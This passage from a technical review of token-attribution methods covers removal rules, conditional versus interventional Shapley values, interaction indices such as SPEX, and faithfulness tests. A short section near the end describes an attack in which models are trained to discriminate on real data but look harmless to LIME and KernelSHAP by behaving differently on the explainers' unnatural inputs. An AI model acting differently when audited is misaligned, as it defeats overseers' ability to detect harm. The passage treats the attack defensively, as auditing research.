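Hase and colleagues then compared five removal rules. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on two datasets, SNLI (pairs of sentences) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, choosing the same tokens for each rule, and measured accuracy. Since the missing information was the same, they attributed differences in accuracy to the rule.

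The two best methods were hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points less accurate than hiding them from attention. For BERT on the same dataset, using zero embeddings was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using mask tokens. Filling in words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The last result is surprising because filling in produces the most natural text. This may be because the new words supply false evidence. When 80% of a review is missing, a fluent replacement can easily turn criticism of the film into praise. The comparison was also uneven. For most rules, Hase and colleagues removed ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction, which tends to raise accuracy, but they used only one set for filling in because it was so slow.

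For BERT-type classifiers, the results support removing a token by replacing it with a mask token or by hiding it from attention. They provide little evidence about using mask tokens in next-token models. They are only indirect evidence for the argument about seeds, because they measure accuracy on damaged text rather than how attributions differ between training runs.

Hase and colleagues propose making damaged inputs familiar to the model during training. They added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Across six datasets, accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared.

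Retraining a model on sentences with missing words adds little work for a company that trains its own classifier. It doesn't help someone who wants to explain a hosted language model, and a retrained copy may not behave like the model people use. Retraining also teaches the model to give the original label when most of the supporting words are gone, so it changes the behaviour the user wants to explain. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it may not completely remove the influence of the prior and the random seed.

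### Filling in plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, had proposed filling in words as a way to avoid unnatural text. Their method replaces a token with many candidates and averages the model's predictions, weighting each candidate by how likely BERT considers it in that position:

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde{x}_i}p(y\mid \tilde{x}_i,x_{-i})\,p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i})$$

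Here y is the label to explain, x<sub>−i</sub> is the text without token i, and x̃<sub>i</sub> is a candidate for the empty place.

In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, which makes the comma look important. Another method averages the classifier's output over many replacements, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 97.7%. Replacing it with "not" gives 45.7%, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.2% there, so it barely affects the average. Over 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding tokens.

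Averaging over candidate replacements takes many model calls. Even after ignoring the least likely candidates, Kim and colleagues needed about 790 replacements per token on average. At that rate, a leave-one-out attribution for a 300-token prompt takes roughly 237,000 calls. Shapley coalitions lack many tokens at once, so one can only sample a few complete fillings for each, and even ten per coalition would multiply the number of calls by ten.

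Pham and colleagues found a more basic problem with using BERT to replace a removed token. If the surrounding words make the token easy to guess, BERT puts the same token back, so the prediction hardly changes and the token gets a score near zero. In "hot air balloons", BERT can recover each word from the other two with a probability of at least 96%. All three words kept scores near zero even after Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, which shows that the scores depended very little on the classifier. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time in their three datasets, so the problem extends beyond a few fixed phrases.

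Pham and colleagues also questioned Kim and colleagues' evidence for the method, which came from a test that replaced important words with BERT's suggestions, as the method itself does. The method ranked first on this test but last when Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead. On four other measures, they found no evidence that it was better than deleting one word at a time.

Filling in missing words helped somewhat when there were many of them. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps for LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, fits a simple model to the scores of texts with words randomly removed. The new rankings did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, though they agreed slightly less with human judgements. Shapley coalitions have a similar number of gaps, so filling in is more worth considering there than in leave-one-out.

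### Conditional and interventional removal

Researchers had been having the same argument about tables of data. One side wants the values of absent features to fit the features that remain, and the other wants them drawn without regard to those features. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, the two scores are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

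where f is the model's output, x is the input to explain, X is a random input from the data and S̄ is the set of absent features. The first score is called conditional and the second interventional. They always agree only if the features are independent of one another. Filling in words with BERT is a form of conditional removal. Deletion and mask tokens are closer to interventional removal with one fixed replacement, because they ignore what the surrounding words suggest.

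Suppose a program flags any text containing "balloon", and its input is "hot air balloon", with "hot air" as one player and "balloon" as the other. With deletion, "balloon" gets all the credit. With conditional removal, the fill-in model restores "balloon" when given "hot air", so either player alone raises the score to nearly its full value. Each gets about half the credit, although the program doesn't check for "hot air".

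Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar example to defend interventional removal. Their model has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. It outputs the first and does not use the second. When both are 1, conditional removal gives each input an attribution of ¼, while interventional removal gives the first ½ and the second zero.

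Conditional removal doesn't break the null-player axiom here, because the axiom applies to the game, and in the conditional game the second input changes the score by revealing the first. But conditional removal would still mislead a user who wants to know what the model uses. Janzing and colleagues therefore treat the inputs as causes of the program's output and find the effect of one input by changing it while leaving the others alone. Chen and colleagues add that this intervenes on the values inside the computer, not on the things in the world that those values describe.

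Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defended conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, where "data manifold" means the set of inputs that resemble real data. They described the alternative as "garbage-in-garbage-out" because it combines values that never occur together and tests the model on inputs unlike its training data.

One of their experiments used a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. They retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, yet its interventional value for sex was zero. It was presumably getting the same information from other features. The conditional values were similar for both networks, so they still showed the dependence on sex.

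Interventional and conditional scores suit different purposes. Suppose a prompt contains "Mrs" and "she", and the model ignores "Mrs" but changes its advice because of "she". A developer who wants to know which word to edit needs an interventional score, which gives "Mrs" zero. An auditor who wants to know whether information about sex affects the advice has reason to prefer a conditional score, which gives "Mrs" some credit because it makes "she" likely.

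Conditional scores also depend on the model that fills the gaps. Kim and colleagues further trained their fill-in model, BERT, on film reviews and then explained the same classifier again. The score for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, because the retrained model was more likely to fill the gaps with these words.

Both approaches have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concluded that conditional removal requires a further model of how the features are related, while interventional removal produces out-of-distribution inputs. Later papers propose compromises. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits interventional removal to inputs that resemble the data, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits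 each value so that it accounts for both the model and the links between features. Applying the first method to prompts would require deciding which altered texts still resemble real ones.

### A response to broken text is still a fact about the model

Defenders of removal can accept much of this criticism. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "No" from 90% to 60%, the model really did respond that way, and the concession by Hase and colleagues supports this. The attribution then measures how this model's output changes as these tokens are removed under this rule.

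That question matters in its own right when users send incomplete text, such as scanned documents with missing words or hurried notes without articles or verbs. An engineer who expects such inputs may want to know which words would change the answer if they were missing, and can test this by deleting them.

People more often ask which words the model relied on in the complete prompt. Its response to the fragment "a child can damage the liver" is weak evidence of how it read the leaflet's full warning. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) repeats the objection that predictions on such fragments are unlikely to reflect the reasoning behind the original answer. For Llama and Mistral models, the paper builds on a test that is meant to be gentler because it chooses tokens at random, with probabilities set by their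 scores. But the test replaces each chosen token's embedding with zeros, and next-token models haven't learned to treat zeros as absence either.

A user can often avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. To find out whether a person's name affects legal advice, an auditor can swap the name for another one and keep the sentence normal. The result measures the difference between the two names, which is what the auditor wanted to know, rather than the total contribution of the name token. When no natural replacement exists, the user can repeat the attribution with a second removal rule. If a token ranks high when the user deletes words but not when the user fills them in, the high rank may be due to broken grammar or to the token being easy to guess. The token then needs further checking before anyone calls it important.

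## Reading the scores when tokens depend on one another

Even an exact Shapley value can mislead when tokens depend on one another, because one number summarises a token's effect alongside many different sets of other tokens. The next four games are small enough to work out by hand, so their values have no sampling error. In each game, the empty prompt scores zero.

### Negation

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not" a score of −0.2, "good" 0.8 and "not good" −0.7. "Not" changes the score by −0.2 if it is added first and by −1.5 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −0.85. "Good" changes the score by +0.8 or −0.5, so its Shapley value is +0.15.

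A reader would conclude that "good" made the verdict slightly more positive. In the actual phrase it does the opposite, since deleting "good" raises the score from −0.7 to −0.2. Most of the result comes from the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

$$v(\text{not good})-v(\text{not})-v(\text{good})=-0.7+0.2-0.8=-1.3$$

The Shapley value adds half of this, −0.65, to each word's own score. A much cruder model that adds up fixed word scores, −0.85 for "not" and 0.15 for "good", would get the same attributions. But it would rate "good" on its own at 0.15 instead of 0.8.

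*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that produce one score per word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. These scores don't show that the two words act together, or that masking "never" alone makes the model's prediction negative.

### Repetition

When a prompt gives the date twice, the Shapley value of 0.5 per mention is a better guide than the leave-one-out score of zero. But two tokens can each get 0.5 for different reasons.

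| How the two tokens work | Score with one | Score with both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither works alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |

Deleting one token changes the answer in the bottom row but not in the top row. The leave-one-out scores distinguish all three cases, so they are worth printing next to the Shapley values. They need only 300 more model calls for a 300-token prompt.

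Repeated tokens also split the credit. If the same date appears ten times, each mention gets a score of 0.1, and a list of the top five tokens may leave out all of them, even though the answer depends entirely on the date.

### Filler

Suppose a prompt has one filler token and one content token. The filler alone scores 0.4, the content token alone scores 1, and the two together score 1. The content token's Shapley value is 0.8. The filler's is 0.2, half of 0.4, even though removing the filler from the real prompt leaves the score at 1.

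All of the filler's credit comes from the coalition without the content token. In a real prompt, that coalition is often damaged text that no user would send. The null-player axiom does not set the filler's credit to zero, because the filler changes the score when it is added to the empty prompt.

The filler's total share grows with the number of filler tokens. If there are nine, any one of which raises the score to 0.4, they add 0.4 between them in every order except those where the content token comes first. That happens in one order out of ten, so the fillers' total share is 0.36. Deleting all nine from the full prompt would leave the score at 1.

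### Words in several pieces

A model's tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. How it splits a word can change the attribution even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose the model answers correctly only if the prompt contains both a certain word and one other token. If the word is a single token, each of the two gets 1/2. If the tokeniser splits the word into three pieces, and the model needs all of them, each of the four tokens gets 1/4, so the word's total rises to 3/4 and the other token's share falls by half.

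Splitting a word into tokens can also lower its total. If either the word or the other token is enough by itself, each again gets 1/2 while the word is whole. After the word is split into three pieces, the other token gets the credit unless all three pieces join before it, so it gets 3/4 and the pieces share 1/4. Comparing a word's total between models with different tokenisers is therefore unsafe.

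### Adding up the scores of a phrase

These examples show that the summed scores of a phrase's tokens need not equal the score of the phrase as one player. The difference comes from the bonuses that belong to groups of tokens. Take a bonus that requires m tokens, r of which are in the phrase. Adding up the token scores gives the phrase r/m of the bonus. When the phrase is one player, the bonus requires only m − r + 1 players, and the phrase gets

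$$\frac{1}{m-r+1}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{r}{m}$$

The two fractions are equal only if r = 1 or r = m. The sum is therefore safe to use when no bonus combines two or more tokens of the phrase with a token outside it. Ordinary prose is unlikely to meet this condition, since the meaning of a phrase usually depends on its surroundings. A user who wants a phrase's score should make the phrase a single player and run the attribution again. Miglani and colleagues recommend this for strongly related parts of a prompt, such as a city and its state, or a name and the pronoun that refers to it.

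Kumar and colleagues describe a related problem with copied features in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose the score requires both features A and B, so each gets 1/2. Adding C, an exact copy of B that can replace it but has no extra effect when both are present, raises A's value to 2/3 and leaves B and C with 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The paper derives the general formula for conditional scores when two features are always equal. Deletion gives the same numbers if a prompt states one of two necessary facts twice. Repeating the fact lowers its total share, although the model's answer is the same.

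### Fair shares and importance

Kumar and colleagues also argue that a fair division of a payoff does not necessarily measure importance. They direct much of their criticism at the additivity axiom, which game theorists have described as "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. The axiom gives sensible results for a model that adds up its features. Without it, a method could satisfy the other axioms by giving every feature that matters an equal share, even if one feature has a far larger effect than the rest.

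Suppose a model multiplies its features, which are independent and each average zero. The expected output is then zero whenever any feature is unknown, so each feature's Shapley value is an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's own value. For example, if two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues also raise an objection about what people want from an explanation. Research suggests that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they prefer causes that were necessary for the outcome. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Shapley values would give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. This ranking agrees with the preference for necessary causes, but a reader can't tell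 from the numbers alone that the beetle needs the temperature and only one of the mutations.

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution holds only under its assumptions, which authors should therefore report. This is a good answer to the objection that the values are wrong. But reporting the assumptions doesn't help a reader tell which of the three rows in the repetition table produced two scores of 0.5, because the score, the baseline and the removal rule are the same for all three.

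### What the numbers cannot tell about nearby inputs

A positive score does not mean that increasing a feature would raise the output, though readers often interpret it that way. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, a model with output 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. For a person with x = 1, the output is 2, so the Shapley value is +2. But the output peaks at x = 1, so raising x would lower the output.

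Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. It holds under these conditions:

- Method: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline inputs. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify.
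- Input: the feature can take any value in an interval around its actual value.
- Baseline: some of the baseline values lie outside the interval that the user is asking about.
- Models: the possible models include those that behave in the way under test near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose a user has only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. By the theorem, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing, because the detection rate that a test can guarantee is never higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate.

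The proof is easy to picture with a single feature, whose SHAP value is the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline. Bending the model's curve far from x, while keeping it fixed near x, can shift that average enough to produce any SHAP value. A curve that rises near x can therefore have the same SHAP value as one that falls there.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a token that can only be present or absent, because there is no interval. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which is closer to the question of what happens if another word replaces this one. A simpler argument covers deletion. In a two-token prompt whose empty version scores zero,

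$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\,v(\{i\})+\tfrac12\,\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The second term contains the leave-one-out score. If the scores have no fixed limits, any Shapley value is compatible with any leave-one-out score, because the score of the token alone can make up the difference. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the leave-one-out score has a weight of only 1/300, so the Shapley value is very weak evidence of the effect of deleting the token from the real prompt.

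The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which describes it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient, which lacks the first property in the list, can reliably detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

Trained models may behave better than a worst-case theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each dataset. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained text, so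 the results are a reason to be cautious about token scores, but they don't measure how reliable those scores are.

Their remedy is to define the question and query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations can be enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, with 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing the effect of deleting a known token takes far fewer evaluations. If the score doesn't vary between runs, it takes one call besides the original.

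Users can learn more from attributions when they already know something about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of plausible models. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but the paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative. In the extreme case where the user knows that the model adds up separate token effects, the Shapley values and the empty prompt's score determine the score of every coalition.

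*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on there being many equally good models, so the result matters much more to someone who expects a ranking to stay the same after retraining than to someone explaining one fixed language model.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They compare Shapley values with sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set explains the prediction if no smaller part of it would also guarantee the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these explanations, and irrelevant otherwise.

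Suppose a program flags an email if it has an attachment or comes from an unknown sender. For an email with an attachment and a known sender, the attachment guarantees the flag, so the sender is irrelevant. But if each feature whose value is withheld is equally likely to take either value, the sender has a Shapley value of −1/8, and the attachment has +3/8.

Huang and Marques-Silva found worse cases, including functions where an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one and others where a relevant feature scores exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some Boolean functions (whose inputs and outputs are all true or false) produce misleading rankings. These results show that such cases exist for exact Shapley values, but not how often they arise in trained models.

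Both problems are easy to reproduce with tokens. If the content word in the filler game is split into three pieces, and the model needs all three for a score of 1, the filler now gets 0.30 and each piece only 0.23. Deleting the filler from the full prompt still doesn't change the score, while deleting any piece lowers it from 1 to 0.4.

Double negation can give both negating tokens a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one reverses the sentence's meaning. In "It is not untrue", suppose the players are "not" and "un" and the rest of the sentence is fixed. The score is +1 if the sentence affirms the claim and −1 if it denies it. With both players or neither, the score is +1, and with only one of them it is −1. Each player's marginal contribution is therefore −2 if it joins first and +2 if it joins second, which averages to zero.

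*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to including coalitions that should be excluded. Game theory allows any group of players to form a coalition, but an explanation should perhaps leave out some sets of features. Some methods for text apply this idea by using grammar to decide which coalitions to allow. The paper also calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but existence proofs can't support such a strong conclusion.

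The email example suggests why. A known sender makes a flag less likely than it would be for an average email, so −1/8 is a reasonable measure of how the sender moved the output away from the average, but a poor guide to what guaranteed the flag. Guarantees are also hard to establish for long prompts. If tokens are removed by deletion, proving that 20 tokens of a 300-token prompt are enough to guarantee the output may require checking every combination of the other 280.

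### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives numbers to groups of tokens as well as single tokens. For a pair i and j, the starting point is their interaction alongside a coalition S that contains neither:

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

A positive interaction means that the two tokens add more together than they do separately, and a negative one often means that they repeat each other. The sign alone doesn't identify the cause, since the interaction is negative both for "not good" (−1.3) and for the repeated date (−1).

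The indices average over S in different ways, so they treat larger groups differently. Suppose an answer scores 1 only when four particular tokens are all present. These tokens form six pairs.

| Index | Value for each pair | Total for the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1 |
| Möbius coefficients (the bonuses themselves) | 0 | 0 |

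The Shapley–Taylor index divides the bonus of a larger group equally among its pairs, so its values add up to the correct total, while the Möbius coefficients put the whole bonus on the group of four. Anyone reporting interactions therefore has to name the index, much as anyone reporting token scores has to name the removal rule.

The number of groups is a greater difficulty. A prompt of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million groups of three and 331 million groups of four. Measuring every pair with all other tokens present takes 45,151 calls and covers only one choice of S. Kang and colleagues report that earlier software for interaction indices could handle only about 20 features.

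Examining only a few tokens that already look important takes far fewer model calls. Ten tokens form 45 pairs, so 56 calls are enough to measure their interactions in the full prompt. This check would uncover the negation and the repeated date if their tokens were in the top ten. It would miss the interaction in "not untrue", because the two players have Shapley values of zero and would not be in the top ten.

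There is also a theoretical reason to score groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower limit on the error of models that add up one contribution per feature when the true function is a sum of two overlapping products. The paper also found that this limit grows exponentially with the number of features, but the error is summed over all subsets of features, whose number grows exponentially too, so the limit is weaker evidence about the error on a typical subset than it first appears. With one contribution per group, a function made of m products needs at most m groups to reach zero error.

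### Searching for the few interactions that matter

Kang and colleagues avoid checking every group by assuming that only a few have a substantial effect. Their method, SPEX, writes the score of each coalition as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Every group of tokens T has a coefficient F(T). The formula adds it if S contains an even number of the group's tokens and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for games. SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

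1. Choose a set of 256 altered prompts by a random rule that makes the coefficients collect into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one of them.
2. Repeat the set 45 times, each time switching a different selection of tokens from present to absent or back. A coefficient changes sign whenever the selection covers an odd number of its group's tokens.
3. Read the group's identity from the pattern of signs, using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.
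4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look for others that they had obscured.

Kang and colleagues use three such sets. This takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 calls for prompts of 216 to 466 tokens, slightly more than a hundred joining orders take for 300 tokens. A smaller version with 16 prompts per set takes 2,208 calls.

They then predicted the scores of 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. The table gives the share of variation in these scores that each method explained for texts of 256 to 511 words. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

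| Task | SPEX | Banzhaf values | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Questions about a paragraph (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

The advantage is clear for the film reviews and small for the generative model, although it was larger for that model on texts of 128 to 255 words (0.67 against 0.43). SPEX found about 100 coefficients per film review and 57 per paragraph, fewer than the number of words in these texts.

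The negative figures for KernelSHAP don't prove that exact Shapley values are useless. The test masks hid about half the words, and Banzhaf values are by definition the best additive prediction for such masks, whereas Shapley values are meant to divide up the full prompt's score. KernelSHAP's estimates may also have been noisy.

The coefficients explain some of the earlier games. A Shapley value can be computed from them without further calls to the model:

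$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

Only groups with an odd number of tokens contribute to the scores. In "not untrue", only the pair has a nonzero coefficient, so both players have scores of zero. In "not good", the interaction of −1.3 gives the pair a coefficient of −0.325, which the formula also leaves out.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an older small model. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley heads away from the five people, and asked the model whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two mentions of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both mentions with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

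For Llama 3.2 3B, SHAP gave positive scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause strain. SPEX gave many of the same words negative scores. Deleting the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 12% to 21%, in line with SPEX. This is only one prompt, but it tests the explanations against an edit a developer might make.

The evidence from human labels is weaker. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, SPEX identified the three labelled sentences among 128 as the strongest group of three. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that annotators listed the supporting facts without marking how they combine. Agreement with the list therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it described their interaction correctly. The paper also notes that SPEX has been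 tested on only a handful of datasets.

*ProxySPEX* presents a successor that needs less computation. It reports that a strong interaction among several tokens usually comes with strong interactions among smaller parts of the group. In its samples of film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the groups one feature smaller were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX scores random coalitions, fits a collection of trees to the results and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit.

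ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The total running time fell by less, to about a third for film reviews and a fifth for image captions, because fitting the trees takes time. ProxySPEX was also better than a sparse additive model at finding influential words. Removing the features it selected changed the output over 20% more.

The shortcut fails when a large group has a strong effect but its parts have none. In simulations with ten random groups of five features and no smaller effects, the trees performed poorly. A prompt in which several negations reverse one another could come close to this pattern. Even when the search succeeds, 200 coefficients for groups of words may be harder to interpret than 300 scores for single tokens.

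## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

Because nobody knows which tokens a large language model really relied on, users can only test an attribution indirectly, with checks that a faithful attribution should pass. Each check catches a different kind of error, so an attribution that passes one may still fail another.

### New random seeds

The simplest check is to run the attribution again with a new random seed and compare the two token rankings. If the model samples its answers, the second run also needs fresh answers, because reusing stored ones would hide part of the variation. The attribution fails if the rank correlation is low or the top five tokens change. KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions failed this check in Yang and colleagues' tests.

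The correlation between runs also indicates how close each run is to the exact Shapley values. Suppose the exact values vary from token to token with a standard deviation of s, and each run adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e. The expected correlations are then

$$r_{\text{two runs}}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},\qquad r_{\text{run and exact}}=\sqrt{r_{\text{two runs}}}$$

If s and e are both 0.005, two runs have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the exact values. Using four times as many joining orders halves e and raises the correlations to 0.8 and 0.89.

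Agreement between runs shows only that the sampling error is small. A method that ranked tokens alphabetically would pass this check perfectly.

### A second removal rule

Next, the user repeats the attribution with a different removal rule, such as replacing absent words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. The correlation between runs with different seeds is the baseline. If two deletion runs have a correlation of 0.9, but a deletion run and a placeholder run have a correlation of 0.4, the ranking depends heavily on the removal rule. A single token fails if it ranks near the top under one rule and near the bottom under the other.

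The removal rule can also change the result of a faithfulness test. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested rankings based on attention and gradients for seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. They then counted how often the top-ranked tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size.

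For Llama 3.2's attention ranking on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, this win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, so neither rule always gives the higher win rate. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the win rates were almost the same, 77.3% and 77.5%, and such agreement is much better evidence than a high win rate under one rule. Basu and Chakraborty didn't test a Shapley method, but testing a Shapley ranking this way would raise the same ambiguity.

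A second rule also makes deliberate deception harder. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but look harmless under LIME and KernelSHAP. The attack works because both methods query the model with unnatural inputs, on which it can behave differently. An auditor who suspects such an attack should include a rule that produces realistic text.

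### Inserting text that should get no credit

In one test, the user adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, confirms that the answer and its probability stay about the same, and computes Shapley scores for the longer prompt. The attribution fails if the new sentence gets a noticeable share of the credit. The user also needs to compare the result with random scores, because they produced half the margin that TokenSHAP did in its injected-word test.

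A 2025 benchmark, *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to long prompts. Each prompt contains a sentence with a password, surrounded by unrelated text, and ends with a question whose answer is the password. The benchmark measures the share of the total score that goes to the instructions, the password sentence and the question. Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods, including TokenSHAP, mainly on Llama 2 7B.

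Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total score went to the unrelated text. Accuracy fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods gave every token nearly the same score. In one example from another method, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

These results give good reason to distrust a long passage's total credit, but they don't show that the ranking is useless. Suppose 100 relevant tokens in a 2,000-token prompt have a combined score of 1, and sampling error gives each of the other 1,900 a score of 0.001. The relevant tokens then get only 1/2.9, or 34%, of the total, although their average score is ten times that of an irrelevant token.

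Exact Shapley values could also fail the benchmark. In coalitions without the password sentence, the unrelated text may affect the probability of the answer and so get some credit, like the filler token in the earlier game. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues introduce their own method, which beats the others by 10 to 30%.

The reverse check uses text with a known effect. Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant words in the training data that reveal the label. They confirm that the trained model uses these words, then check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This is one of the few tests in which part of the right answer is known. The protocol requires training a model, so a user of a hosted model would have to plant a rule in the prompt instead, such as "answer No if the text mentions aspirin".

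### Deleting the top-ranked tokens

The most common test deletes tokens from the highest-ranked down and records the model's output score after each deletion. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The ranking fails if the score barely moves or falls no faster than when the user deletes random tokens. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked tokens and checks whether the score stays high.

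The table applies the deletion test to "not too bad", with the invented scores from before.

| Ranking | Full prompt | One deleted | Two deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: not, too, bad | 74 | 14 | 8 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out: not, bad, too | 74 | 14 | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley ranking does better because its average score is lower, 36.5 compared with 47. But the difference comes entirely from the model's response to "bad" on its own, which is weak evidence of how it processed the original phrase.

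Judging a deletion-based method by deletion is also circular. When the test deletes one token i, the drop it measures is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is that token's leave-one-out score. So no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores at choosing the first token to delete, whatever the model relied on in the complete prompt. The method and the test can also share an error. If deleting a preposition disrupts the model's output, a deletion-based method ranks the preposition highly, and the test then appears to confirm the ranking by deleting it again.

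A deletion test can still reveal sampling errors and software bugs, but it is unfair as a contest between deletion-based methods and others.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found signs of this bias when they compared four methods for attributing answers to passages. One common measure is how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of passages. ContextCite, which learns its scores from such removals, got 0.97 on one question-answering dataset with Llama 3 8B. TracLLM, which searches for important passages, got 0.64, and TokenShapley, the lookup method, got 0.39.

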